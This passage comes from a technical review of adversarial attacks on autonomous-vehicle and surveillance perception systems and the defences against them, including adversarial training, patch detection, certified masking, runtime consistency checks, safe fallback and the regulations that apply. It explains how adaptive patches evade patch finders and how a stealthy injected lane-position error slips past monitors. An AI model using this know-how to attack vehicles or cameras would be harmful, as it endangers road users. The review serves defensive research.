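The filter also has to come before any amplifier that the vibration could saturate. Otherwise, saturation can turn the vibration into a constant offset, which the filter lets through because it looks like a genuine reading. Xiao and colleagues point out that most defences treat each component separately and overlook such interactions. They recommend simulating the components together during design.

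Random sampling counters aliasing, which can make a vibration at the sampling rate look like a constant error. If the sensor randomly delays each reading by up to a full vibration cycle, each reading falls at a random point in the vibration. For a vibration of strength *A*, the average error over 100 readings is then typically about 0.07*A*, whereas with fixed timing it could be as large as *A*. The attacker can still make individual readings noisy but can no longer control the sensor's output.

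A dummy circuit picks up the same radio interference as the real sensor but doesn't respond to whatever the sensor measures. If *s* is the true signal and *e* is the interference, the outputs are:

real sensor: *s* + *e*

dummy circuit: *e*

Any output from the dummy therefore reveals interference. Subtracting that output from the real reading could also recover *s*, but only if both circuits respond almost identically.

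Most of these measures have drawbacks in normal use. A less sensitive transducer may miss weak signals, and shielding adds bulk and must leave an opening for whatever the sensor measures. A voice microphone can block ultrasound because it doesn't need it, but a surveillance camera that relies on infrared lamps can't block infrared light.

### Why redundant sensors can fail together

Redundancy works only if an attacker can't disturb all the sensors at once. Interference that travels along a shared power or ground line can reach all of them. Suppose three identical temperature sensors read 19.9, 20.0 and 20.1 degrees, and the system uses the middle value. If a signal on their power line adds 5 degrees to each reading, the system gets 24.9, 25.0 and 25.1. The sensors still agree, so a majority vote won't catch the error.

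Signals lose little strength along a cable, and some of the attacks Xiao and colleagues reviewed worked from more than 10 metres away. Separate power supplies would help, as would circuits that better reject supply fluctuations, which the team rates as a low-cost measure.

Adding sensors can also require redesigning the circuit board and the control software. The team suggests a cheaper alternative, which is to build several transducers with different resonant frequencies into one accelerometer. This should help against acoustic attacks, but the transducers would probably still share a power line.

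### Adversarial training

Defences for the model can act before, inside or after it, according to Wei and colleagues. Adversarial training changes the model itself by teaching it with attacked images. It solves a min-max problem:

min over *θ* of the average, over training images, of [max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*), *y*)]

Here *θ* stands for the model's parameters, *x* is an image, *y* is the correct answer and *L* measures the model's error. The inner maximum is the usual search for an adversarial example, limited to a set *S* of permitted changes *δ*. The outer minimum adjusts the model to reduce its error on those examples. Training alternates between the two, generating new attacks as the model improves.

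The search makes training take much more computation, roughly eleven times as much if each attack takes ten steps. Object detection needs even more because one image may contain many objects, each with many possible patch positions. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calculates that extending one earlier method to detectors would require *n* × *k* × (1 + *t*) passes through the network per training step, for *n* objects, *k* attack steps and *t* candidate positions. With 7 objects, 10 steps and 4 positions, that is 350 passes. *IPG* (2025) also calls it impractical to generate a new patch at every training step.

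PBCAT needs only one pass because it uses the same calculation to update the model and the attack. It puts a patch at a random position on an object, divides the patch into 64 squares and keeps the half that affect the model's error most. It also adds faint noise to the whole image.

The table shows average precision for detecting people with Faster R-CNN. The attacker had full knowledge of each model. AdvPatch is a patch attack, while AdvTexture and AdvCaT cover a person's clothing.

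| Training | Clean photographs | AdvPatch | Clean rendered scenes | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.2% | 37.3% | 86.4% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial, faint noise only | 95.9% | 56.1% | 92.5% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | 92.5% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

PBCAT lowered accuracy on clean photographs by only 0.8 percentage points. Li and colleagues say it is still unknown whether some loss is unavoidable. Training took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for the version with faint noise only. Those hours exclude the earlier adversarial training of the network that both versions started from. The team didn't test YOLO detectors, which are popular on small devices, because no adversarially trained starting network existed for them. An adversarially trained detector runs as fast as an ordinary one, which is a major advantage on edge hardware.

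The main weakness is that training reduces the model's error on the kinds of change in *S*, with no guarantee for other kinds. When Li and colleagues trained on square patches alone, the detector scored only 1.6% against AdvTexture and 0.8% against AdvCaT.

It also scored only 35.4% against AdvPatch, no better than with standard training. This may be because the training patches could change each pixel by at most a quarter of the brightness range, while AdvPatch can use all of it. Adding faint noise to the training raised the three scores to 24.9%, 19.5% and 72.8%.

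Making *S* larger doesn't solve the problem. In another experiment, doubling the side length of the training patches reduced the score against AdvTexture from 50.8% to 24.6%, perhaps because large patches hide too much of the object for the model to learn from. The benefit also depends on the detector, since one called DN-DETR scored only 16.8% against AdvTexture when trained with PBCAT.

There is little evidence of how well the PBCAT detector resists physical attacks. The team ran it on four videos of people in adversarial clothing, and it found the people in most frames. But the researchers who supplied the videos had designed the clothing to fool other detectors, so the test doesn't show how well PBCAT would resist a printed attack adapted to it.

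### Finding and removing patches

Instead of retraining the model, a system can look for a patch and remove it before the model receives the image. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBlock*, do this in three steps. Their software first cuts the image into overlapping chunks and compares each with its neighbours using mutual information:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = sum over *x*, *y* of *p*(*x*, *y*) log [*p*(*x*, *y*)/(*p*(*x*)*p*(*y*))]

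Here *p*(*x*, *y*) is how often pixel value *x* in one chunk occurs with value *y* in the other, and *p*(*x*) and *p*(*y*) are how often each occurs overall. The result is zero if the pixel values in the two chunks are independent. Chunks that contain an adversarial patch tend to give unusually high results.

In the second step, an isolation forest algorithm repeatedly splits the chunks into groups. A chunk that ends up alone after only a few splits is unusual, so the software treats it as suspicious. The software then simplifies these chunks, keeping 85% to 90% of their information, which disrupts the patch without blacking out that part of the picture.

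On a Jetson Orin Nano, another of Nvidia's small computers, a vision transformer classified 83.95% of clean images correctly but only 0.05% of images with a patch. PatchBlock raised accuracy on images with a patch to 78.10%. For person detection with YOLOv4, it raised average precision on one set of photographs from 14.28% to 92.86%, compared with 100% on clean images.

The speed is less impressive. The table gives the time per image in seconds.

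| Device | Vision transformer alone | PatchBlock, classification | PatchBlock, person detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop with a graphics card | 0.023 | 0.073 | 0.326 |
| Jetson Orin | 0.095 | 0.198 | 0.782 |
| Jetson Orin Nano | 0.092 | 0.316 | 1.384 |

Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe these times as feasible for real-time use, but a car at 50 km/h covers about 19 metres in 1.384 seconds. PatchBlock runs on the main processor while the model runs on the graphics processor, so the device can work on several images at once. It therefore handles more images per second, but the delay for each one is no shorter. That delay may be acceptable for a camera watching a car park.

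PatchBlock used 15.8 joules per batch of images, less than two similar defences, ODDR (20.6 joules) and Jedi (48.9 joules). The tests covered only published digital attacks, not printed patches or attacks adapted to PatchBlock.

### What an adaptive attack changes

A patch finder looks for something that distinguishes patches from ordinary scenes, such as sharp changes in colour. An adaptive attacker includes the patch finder in the optimisation:

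maximise (error of the detector) − *λ* × (suspicion score from the patch finder)

The weight *λ* determines how much strength the attacker gives up to avoid being noticed. If the defence looks for sharp changes, the optimisation produces a smoother patch that still fools the detector. Some defences include a step that makes gradients hard to calculate, but an attacker can often replace that step with a smooth approximation. If the defence makes random choices, the attacker can average over many runs.

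Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested 11 defences on 94,000 images with patches. Most of the patches were designed with the detector in mind but not the defence, whereas Li and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence. Both teams tested Faster R-CNN on detecting people, and five defences appear in both studies.

| Defence | Zheng and colleagues: patches not adapted to the defence | Li and colleagues: adaptive patches |
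|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 37.3% |
| LGS | 80.6% | 24.1% |
| Adyolo | 72.8% | 39.0% |
| NAPGuard | 85.8% | 47.0% |
| SAC | 65.8% | 57.1% |
| Jedi | 68.1% | 64.4% |

The two tests used different images and patches, so small differences in score mean little. But the three defences that scored highest in the first test, NAPGuard, LGS and Adyolo, scored lowest in the second. LGS, which smooths areas with sharp changes, did worse than no defence. In Li and colleagues' comparison, none of the ten defences without adversarial training scored above 6% against adaptive clothing patterns.

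Zheng and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks. PAD resisted them best, probably because it relies on a large segmentation model that is hard to optimise against. DIFFender resisted them better than NutNet because it includes randomness. Jedi and Zmask detect properties that a patch needs to work, so hiding those properties also weakens the attack.

The more resistant defences were mostly slow. PAD took about 32 seconds per image, DIFFender 12 seconds, Jedi 3.4 seconds and Zmask 0.4 seconds. SAC needed only 44 milliseconds but was easy to bypass. NutNet took 71 milliseconds and had the best average score, 76.5%, against patches that weren't adapted to it.

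Patch finders can also fail when a patch looks unfamiliar. Against a natural-looking patch called GNAP, SAC made no difference and DIFFender reduced detection. Retraining on a wider variety of patches helped. It raised SAC's score against one unfamiliar patch from 4.2% to 71.3%, but Adyolo's only from 18.3% to 22.4%.

Zheng and colleagues also printed 30 patches and took 540 photographs of them at different distances, angles and light levels. Defences that did well in digital tests generally did well on these photographs too, but PAD fell behind many of the others because it often mistook people for patches. Detection was worst when the camera viewed the patch nearly head-on.

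In *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri propose scoring defences on speed, resource use, adaptability to new threats and how easily people can interpret them. Of the 115 papers on defences in their survey, only 33 dealt specifically with autonomous systems. The others came from general computer vision research, which often puts less emphasis on delay and power use.

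### A certified defence, step by step

A certified defence is proven to withstand adaptive attackers, but only within stated limits. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) presents double masking, a method for image classification that covers parts of the image with blank squares, placed so that at least one hides the whole adversarial patch wherever it is.

Take an image of 224 by 224 pixels and a square patch of at most 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the image. With *k* = 6 mask positions along each side, the spacing *s* and the width *m* of the masks are:

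*s* = (224 − 32 + 1)/6, rounded up = 33 pixels

*m* = 32 + 33 − 1 = 64 pixels

The masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160, with the last one moved back to fit inside the image. Neighbouring masks overlap by at least 31 pixels, so a 32-pixel patch that sticks out of one mask fits entirely inside the next. Six positions in each direction give 36 masks.

The defended classifier then works as follows:

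1. It classifies the image 36 times, with a different mask each time. If all the labels agree, it outputs that label.
2. If they disagree, it takes each mask that produced a minority label and adds every possible second mask. If the label stays the same throughout, it outputs that label.
3. If no minority label passes this test, it outputs the majority label.

Certifying a test image requires a clean version whose correct label is known. The model classifies this version under every set of one or two masks. With 36 masks, there are 36 single masks and 36 × 35/2 = 630 pairs, for a total of 666 sets. If the model gives the correct label for all 666, no patch within the size limit can make the defended classifier mislabel that image.

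The proof follows the three steps. In step 1, the masks can't all give the same wrong label, because one of them hides the whole patch and therefore gives the correct label. A wrong minority label can't pass step 2, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the correct label. Step 3 can't output a wrong majority label, because the correct label would already have passed step 2. The proof holds for any pattern the attacker puts on the patch.

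On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the defended vision transformer classified 83.9% of clean images correctly, compared with 84.8% for the undefended model. Its certified accuracy, the share of test images it is proven to classify correctly under attack, was 62.1%. Its actual accuracy under attack may be higher. These results are from 2021, and newer ones are better. *CertMask* (2025) reports 84.5% clean and 75.5% robust accuracy against a 2% patch, compared with 82.4% and 64.9% for an earlier certified defence.

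The guarantee depends heavily on the assumed size and number of patches. For a patch of 112 by 112 pixels, the certified accuracy of Xiang and colleagues' method fell to 20.5%. In a test on 500 images, it was 63.2% for one patch covering 2% of the image and 45.8% for two patches covering 1% each. The guarantee does not hold if a patch is larger than the assumed limit.

Double masking is also slow, at 672 milliseconds per image with 36 masks. Using fewer, larger masks cut this to 79 milliseconds, but certified accuracy dropped to 44.3%. Edge devices would take longer. The vision transformer that Chattopadhyay and colleagues ran on the Orin Nano took 92 milliseconds per image, so running it once for each of 36 masks would take about 3.3 seconds, not counting any second round of masks. Xiang and colleagues suggest checking only some of the frames in a video.

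Certification needs the correct label, so certified accuracy can be measured on a set of test images but not on a picture a car's camera has just taken. *MRCert* (2026) tries to certify images after deployment, when they may already contain a patch.

Other methods guarantee only that the system will detect an attack, not that it will recover the right label. This guarantee is easier to prove, and one such method reached 74.3% on ImageNet. However, an attacker could use a patch to trigger constant warnings, which is a serious problem for a car with no driver to take over. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports that two earlier methods do not guarantee a warning for images that the model misclassifies even without a patch.

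### What changes for object detection

A classifier gives one label for the whole image, while a detector finds an unknown number of objects and draws a box around each. A proof of a detector's robustness therefore has to specify what counts as a failure, such as a pedestrian going undetected or a box moving too far. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) takes an intermediate step by extending double masking to images with several labels, but driving also requires knowing where each object is.

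Masks also do more damage in street scenes. In the example above, each mask covers about 8% of the image. A dog that fills most of a photograph usually remains recognisable, but a distant pedestrian can disappear behind a single mask. The detector then misses the pedestrian in at least one masked image, so a test like the one for classification would fail.

ObjectSeeker, a certified defence for detectors, divides the image along vertical and horizontal lines and hides one side at a time, so that some of the partial images contain no patch. It then combines the objects it finds in the partial images. Zheng and colleagues, who compared ObjectSeeker with defences that offer no guarantee, report that the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of patches.

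With one patch per scene, YOLOv3 scored 32.2% without a defence, 69.2% with ObjectSeeker and 87.4% with NutNet. The patches were not adapted to the defences, which favours NutNet. An adaptive attack could lower NutNet's score by an unknown amount, but ObjectSeeker's guarantee would still hold for the objects it can certify.

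## Runtime checks, safe fallback and what products must have

Hardening a sensor or a model reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them, and even certified defences hold only within stated limits. A system therefore also needs runtime checks, which look for readings that could not all come from the same real scene. These checks must distinguish attacks from ordinary sensor errors, though they don't have to recognise the particular attack. The system then needs a safe way to respond to an alarm.

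### What the checks compare

One check compares sensors that observe the same thing. Neighbouring cameras on a car often have overlapping views, so a pedestrian in the shared area should appear in both images. *AD²* trains a classifier to detect mismatches between overlapping cameras and between successive frames. Comparing successive frames helps because real objects move smoothly. A pedestrian whose position jumps 3 metres in a tenth of a second would be moving at 108 km/h, so at least one of the two detections is probably wrong.

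Other checks rely on physics. A solid object blocks laser light, so a LiDAR sensor should record no ground in the object's shadow. For a sensor at height *H* and an object of height *h* at distance *d*, the shadow on flat ground has a length of:

*L* = *dh*/(*H* − *h*)

If a sensor is 2 metres above the road, an object 1 metre high and 10 metres away should hide the 10 metres of road behind it. If the sensor still records the road there, the object may consist of injected points.

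A vehicle can also compare its commands with its movement. If a car's axles are a distance *W* apart and its front wheels are turned by an angle *δ*, then at speed *v* it should turn at about *v* tan *δ*/*W*. At 36 km/h, with *W* = 2.8 metres and *δ* = 2 degrees, that is about 7 degrees per second. If the gyroscope reports 20 degrees per second, either the reading is false or the car is skidding.

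*GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) compares GPS data with the speed, steering and pedal readings of a commercially available car. It uses the largest error observed between them as its detection threshold. This avoids false alarms on that data, but an attacker can still cause any error below the threshold undetected.

Knowing how a system compares its readings helps an attacker falsify them consistently, according to *Security by Design Issues in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) gives an example. An attacker with access to a simulated car's internal network altered one value, the car's reported position in its lane. The false value was the expected one plus a small error that gradually increased. The car ended up 1.25 metres out of position and spent 9.2 seconds outside its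 lane. Seven monitors, set to a normal false-alarm rate of 1%, raised alarms at most 2.4% of the time. Cruder attacks set them off 66% to 100% of the time.

That attacker could write exact values, which is much harder with light or sound. According to Zhang, Luo and colleagues, many physical attacks are too imprecise or intermittent to keep all the readings consistent. They add that these checks work best outdoors, where there are many things to compare.

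### Three published checkers

Mirror attacks show why the choice of physical rule matters. *MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) tested older LiDAR checks on phantom vehicles created by a roadside mirror. An occlusion check and a check for consistency over time both missed all 191 phantoms. A shadow check couldn't distinguish the phantoms from real vehicles, probably because the laser beams that create a phantom record nothing behind it.

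MirrorGuard uses the distance, direction and brightness of each LiDAR return. It works in three steps:

1. It finds flat, upright surfaces that could be mirrors.
2. It looks for objects that appear behind one of these surfaces. A mirror is opaque, so the sensor can't be seeing them directly.
3. It checks over several scans whether the object persists and is unusually dark. If so, it deletes the object's points.

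The darkness test works because the light bounces off the mirror twice. If the mirror reflects a share *ρ* of the light each time, only *ρ*² remains, or 16% for *ρ* = 0.4. In the real recordings, the phantoms were 14% to 17% as bright as their background.

In simulation with the Autoware driving software, the car stopped for the phantom in all 20 unprotected drives and in none of the 20 with MirrorGuard. At 35 km/h, however, MirrorGuard missed the phantom in 2 of 10 simulated drives because the phantom appeared in too few scans. Doubling the phantom's brightness reduced the share of points it removed in simulation from 98.7% to 81.6%. MirrorGuard doesn't cover moving mirrors, curved mirrors or mirrors that hide objects.

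The second checker looks for GNSS spoofing that starts too gently to cause an obvious jump. Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026), in *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection*, compare the movement between successive GNSS positions with the movement that the car's other sensors measure. The software subtracts the normal level of disagreement and adds up what is left:

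*a*ₜ = max(0, *ρa*ₜ₋₁ + *q*ₜ)

Here *q*ₜ is the excess disagreement at time *t*, *a*ₜ is the running total, and *ρ* determines how slowly old evidence fades. With *ρ* = 0.9, an excess of 0.5 at every step builds toward 5, while a single spike soon fades. A neural network estimates the probability of spoofing from this total, the latest disagreement and its recent changes. The alarm sounds if that probability stays above a threshold for several steps. Without the running total, the share of spoofed samples detected in the main test fell from 84.8% to 12.0%.

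The third checker comes from researchers at the chip maker Qualcomm. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, run two models on the same camera image. One draws boxes around objects, and the other traces their outlines. Two detections match if they have the same label and overlap enough. If *A* and *B* are the shares of each model's detections that have a match, the consistency score is:

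*C* = 2*AB*/(*A* + *B*)

Suppose the first model finds 10 objects, the second finds 8, and 6 of them match. Then *A* = 0.6, *B* = 0.75 and *C* = 0.67. A score below a chosen threshold triggers the alarm.

| Checker and test | Attacks detected | False alarms | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| MirrorGuard, nine real recordings | 96.3% of phantom points | 483 of 22.9 million other points | 59 milliseconds of processing per scan |
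| Sabir and colleagues, main dataset | 84.8% of spoofed samples, every attack | 0.27% of normal samples | 3.5 seconds |
| Sabir and colleagues, second dataset | 95.4% of spoofed samples, 3 of 4 attacks | 1.3% of normal samples | 19 seconds |
| Sabir and colleagues, third dataset | 83.0% of spoofed samples, both attacks | 12.7% of normal samples | 35 seconds |
| Chen and colleagues, digital attacks | AUC of up to 99.9% | Depends on the threshold | Decides from one image |

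MirrorGuard's processing time is only part of the delay. The system holds back points near a suspected mirror until it has received enough scans, so in simulation those points reached the driving software after 0.73 seconds. A car at 30 km/h travels 6.1 metres in that time.

The GNSS results show how much performance can change with new data. At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels 49 metres during a 3.5-second delay and almost half a kilometre during a 35-second delay. On the third dataset, an existing Kalman filter detector was faster, averaging 25.5 seconds, and raised no false alarms.

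The Qualcomm result is harder to apply to everyday use. An AUC of 99.9% means that a randomly chosen attacked image scores lower than a randomly chosen clean one 99.9% of the time, but it doesn't measure how many false alarms a car would have. The attacks also targeted one model at a time, while an adaptive attacker would try to make both models give the same wrong answer. The method did detect a printed patch that hid traffic signs, but in only one physical test.

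### Why rare false alarms add up

Consider a hypothetical checker that makes 10 checks a second and raises one false alarm per 100,000 checks. It would make 36,000 checks an hour, so the number of false alarms would be:

36,000/100,000 = 0.36 per hour

That is about one false alarm every 2.8 hours of driving. A fleet of 1,000 such cars, each driving 10 hours a day, would have 3,600 false alarms a day. If the fleet also faced one real attack a day and the checker always detected it, only one alarm in 3,601 would be real.

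Requiring two alarms in a row would reduce false alarms to about one in 32 years of continuous driving, but only if errors were independent. On the third GNSS dataset, the checker by Sabir and colleagues raised false alarms on 29 samples, all from only two episodes.

Demonstrating a low false-alarm rate also takes a lot of driving. MirrorGuard deleted nothing in 4,844 simulated scans without an attack, which is about eight minutes of driving at ten scans a second. If a test finds no errors in *n* independent checks, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For MirrorGuard, that limit is 0.06%, or 22 false alarms an hour. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take 300,000 checks without an error, or more than eight hours of driving. It would take longer still if false alarms tend to occur together in neighbouring scans.

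### What happens after an alarm

An alarm usually shows that two readings disagree, but not which one is wrong. Comparing a third sensor can help. If a car's GNSS disagrees with both its LiDAR and its IMU, but the LiDAR and IMU agree with each other, the GNSS reading is probably false. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) describes software that estimates how likely each sensor is to be under attack and updates the estimate after each alarm. The software probes for more evidence when the estimate is uncertain and disables sensors that seem compromised.

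A car can also give a suspect sensor less weight without switching it off. In the earlier Kalman filter example, a false GNSS position moved the estimate by 1.6 metres. Raising the assumed GNSS variance from 0.25 to 25 m² would reduce that shift to about 8 centimetres.

Slowing down gives the car more time to resolve a disagreement. If its brakes take a second to engage and then slow it by 6 metres per second every second, it needs 30 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only 14 metres from 30 km/h.

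If the disagreement continues, a driver-assistance system can hand control to the driver, who needs time to react. A driverless car has to stop by itself. The safest place to stop is usually off the road, but a car whose sensors can no longer detect what is beside it may have to stop in its lane.

A remote operator may recognise a mirror or a printed pedestrian immediately. But a false camera image can deceive the operator too, and jamming can cut the connection, so the car must be able to stop on its own.

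In surveillance, the main fallback is for a person to review the footage, which can catch someone in adversarial clothing. But at the false-alarm rate in the hypothetical example, 100 cameras would produce 36 false alarms an hour. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take 72 minutes, more than one guard can manage.

### Stopping a car on purpose

If a car stops whenever a runtime check raises an alarm, an attacker can stop it without creating a convincing false pedestrian. Any large enough disagreement between the signals being compared will trigger the alarm, and jamming a sensor may be enough to cause one.

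Even a short stop can be dangerous. In simulations by Bouferroum and colleagues, cars without MirrorGuard halted for a median of 0.88 seconds. When the team added a following car whose driver took 1.75 seconds to react, that car hit the one in front in all five runs. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) describes a simulated attack in which false data from another vehicle caused hard braking on a clear road. A defence called PoseGuard made the attack less successful and took less than 5 milliseconds, but according to the paper it is not a guaranteed solution.

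Some attacks use real objects that the sensors detect correctly. Zhang, Luo and colleagues cite research in which objects at carefully chosen positions made planning software brake or take detours unnecessarily. A consistency check wouldn't help, because none of the readings are false.

An attacker might also exploit the fallback by making a working sensor look unreliable. If the car then ignored its LiDAR and relied on its camera, an adversarial patch could become more effective.

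A graded response reduces these risks. The car could slow gently after a brief disagreement and brake hard only if the danger is close or another sensor confirms it. But slowing gently at first gives a removal attack more time to work. If several cars stop unexpectedly at the same place, the fleet operator can route others around it and send someone to look.

### What the rules require

As of December 2026, none of the main European rules or international standards sets a specific test against false physical inputs. The table's application dates for the vehicle regulation come from VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*. The AI Act date reflects an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

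| Rule | Covers | Main exemptions | Dates | Relevant requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Motor vehicles and trailers with an electronic control unit | Vehicles without such a unit | All new vehicles in the EU since 7 July 2024; new types in Great Britain since 1 June 2026 | Risk process, plus security tests |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Electronic systems in series-production road vehicles | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | Published in 2021 | Risk process |
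| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in safety-related systems of series-production road vehicles | Mopeds; also voluntary | Published in December 2024 | Safety process |
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Remote biometric identification, among other uses | Most rules don't apply directly to cars | 2 December 2027 for biometrics | Measures against adversarial examples where appropriate |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Connected hardware and software, including security cameras | Cars, lorries and buses under EU type approval | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026; most others from 11 December 2027 | Risk assessment and regular security tests |

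UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires a manufacturer to have a certified cybersecurity management system and to assess the risks to each type of vehicle. The certificate is valid for at most three years. The manufacturer must also test its security measures, detect and respond to attacks, and log data for investigations. The approval authority then tests a sample of the measures, concentrating on risks that the assessment rates as high.

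The extent of physical testing therefore depends largely on the risk assessment. If a manufacturer rates laser attacks as a low risk, the authority may never test for them. The regulation also defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, so it is unclear whether a sticker on a stop sign counts. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023) records that an amendment was adopted to improve the explanations and examples of spoofing threats, but better examples don't set a standard that vehicles must pass. The United States doesn't apply the regulation, although many robotaxis operate there.

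According to VicOne, manufacturers widely use the engineering standard ISO/SAE 21434 to comply with Regulation 155. The standard rates risk by combining an attack's feasibility with its potential impact. ud din and Ahmed found that this method gave their nearly undetectable attack the same risk value as four attacks that monitors detected easily. They propose including measured detection rates in the rating. Otherwise, a manufacturer can complete the assessment without knowing how well its runtime checks work.

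ISO/PAS 8800 deals with unsafe behaviour caused by an AI model's limitations or by faults in its design and hardware. It clearly covers a model that misses pedestrians in fog. The standard can help a manufacturer make a model more reliable, but it doesn't list attacks that the model must withstand.

Article 15 of the AI Act is the most explicit rule about attacks on models. It requires high-risk systems to be robust and secure and, where appropriate, to include measures that prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples. It doesn't specify which tests to use. Gupta and Passerone still describe a standardised robustness assessment for vehicle vision as future research, so regulators don't yet have an obvious test to adopt.

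Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) restricts how the Act applies to products covered by certain other EU laws, including the vehicle approval rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* explains the same approach for machinery, where the Commission must write the AI requirements into the machinery rules. For cars, the Act requires the Commission to take its requirements into account in future vehicle rules. A summary by FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists automotive safety components under a deadline of 2 August 2028, but most of the high-risk obligations won't apply to them directly because of this exemption.

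The Act regulates surveillance systems according to what they do. It classes remote biometric identification, such as searching a crowd for a face, as high-risk, but not face scanners that only confirm a person's claimed identity. Cameras that detect people without identifying them are usually not high-risk either. Since February 2025, the Act has banned police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces, with narrow exceptions such as searching for a missing person.

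The high-risk rules require at least two qualified people to separately verify a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border control. This check could stop an impersonation attack if the false match looks wrong to the people verifying it, but it wouldn't help against evasion, because a missed face produces no match to verify.

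The **Cyber Resilience Act** covers the cameras themselves, whether or not they identify people. Manufacturers must assess cybersecurity risks, limit the attack surface, fix vulnerabilities and test security regularly. They already have to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. These duties address the password and software flaws behind the large camera break-ins. It is less clear whether a detector's weakness to patterned clothing counts as a vulnerability the manufacturer must fix.

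### What manufacturers disclose

Waymo's description of its onboard trajectory check gives no detection or false-alarm rates for sensor attacks. Tesla and other driver-assistance makers don't appear to publish these rates either. Outside researchers had to discover through tests that several cars use spatial memorization.

Random timing and pulse fingerprinting in LiDAR sensors are the clearest examples of defences in products on sale, but independent researchers have produced the most detailed evidence of how they perform under attack. The Qualcomm paper shows that a major supplier is working on runtime checks, but it does not show that any car uses the check it describes.

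The notices from camera makers Dahua and Axis concern software flaws and updates. They contain no results for adversarial clothing, infrared light or false heat patterns, so a buyer can't compare two cameras on these risks without testing them.

A lack of published results doesn't prove that a product has no defences. Companies may keep their defences secret to avoid helping attackers, and Regulation 155 requires authorities to keep a manufacturer's proprietary information confidential. A car maker could have tested its vehicles against false LiDAR points and shown the results to the approval authority without making them public.
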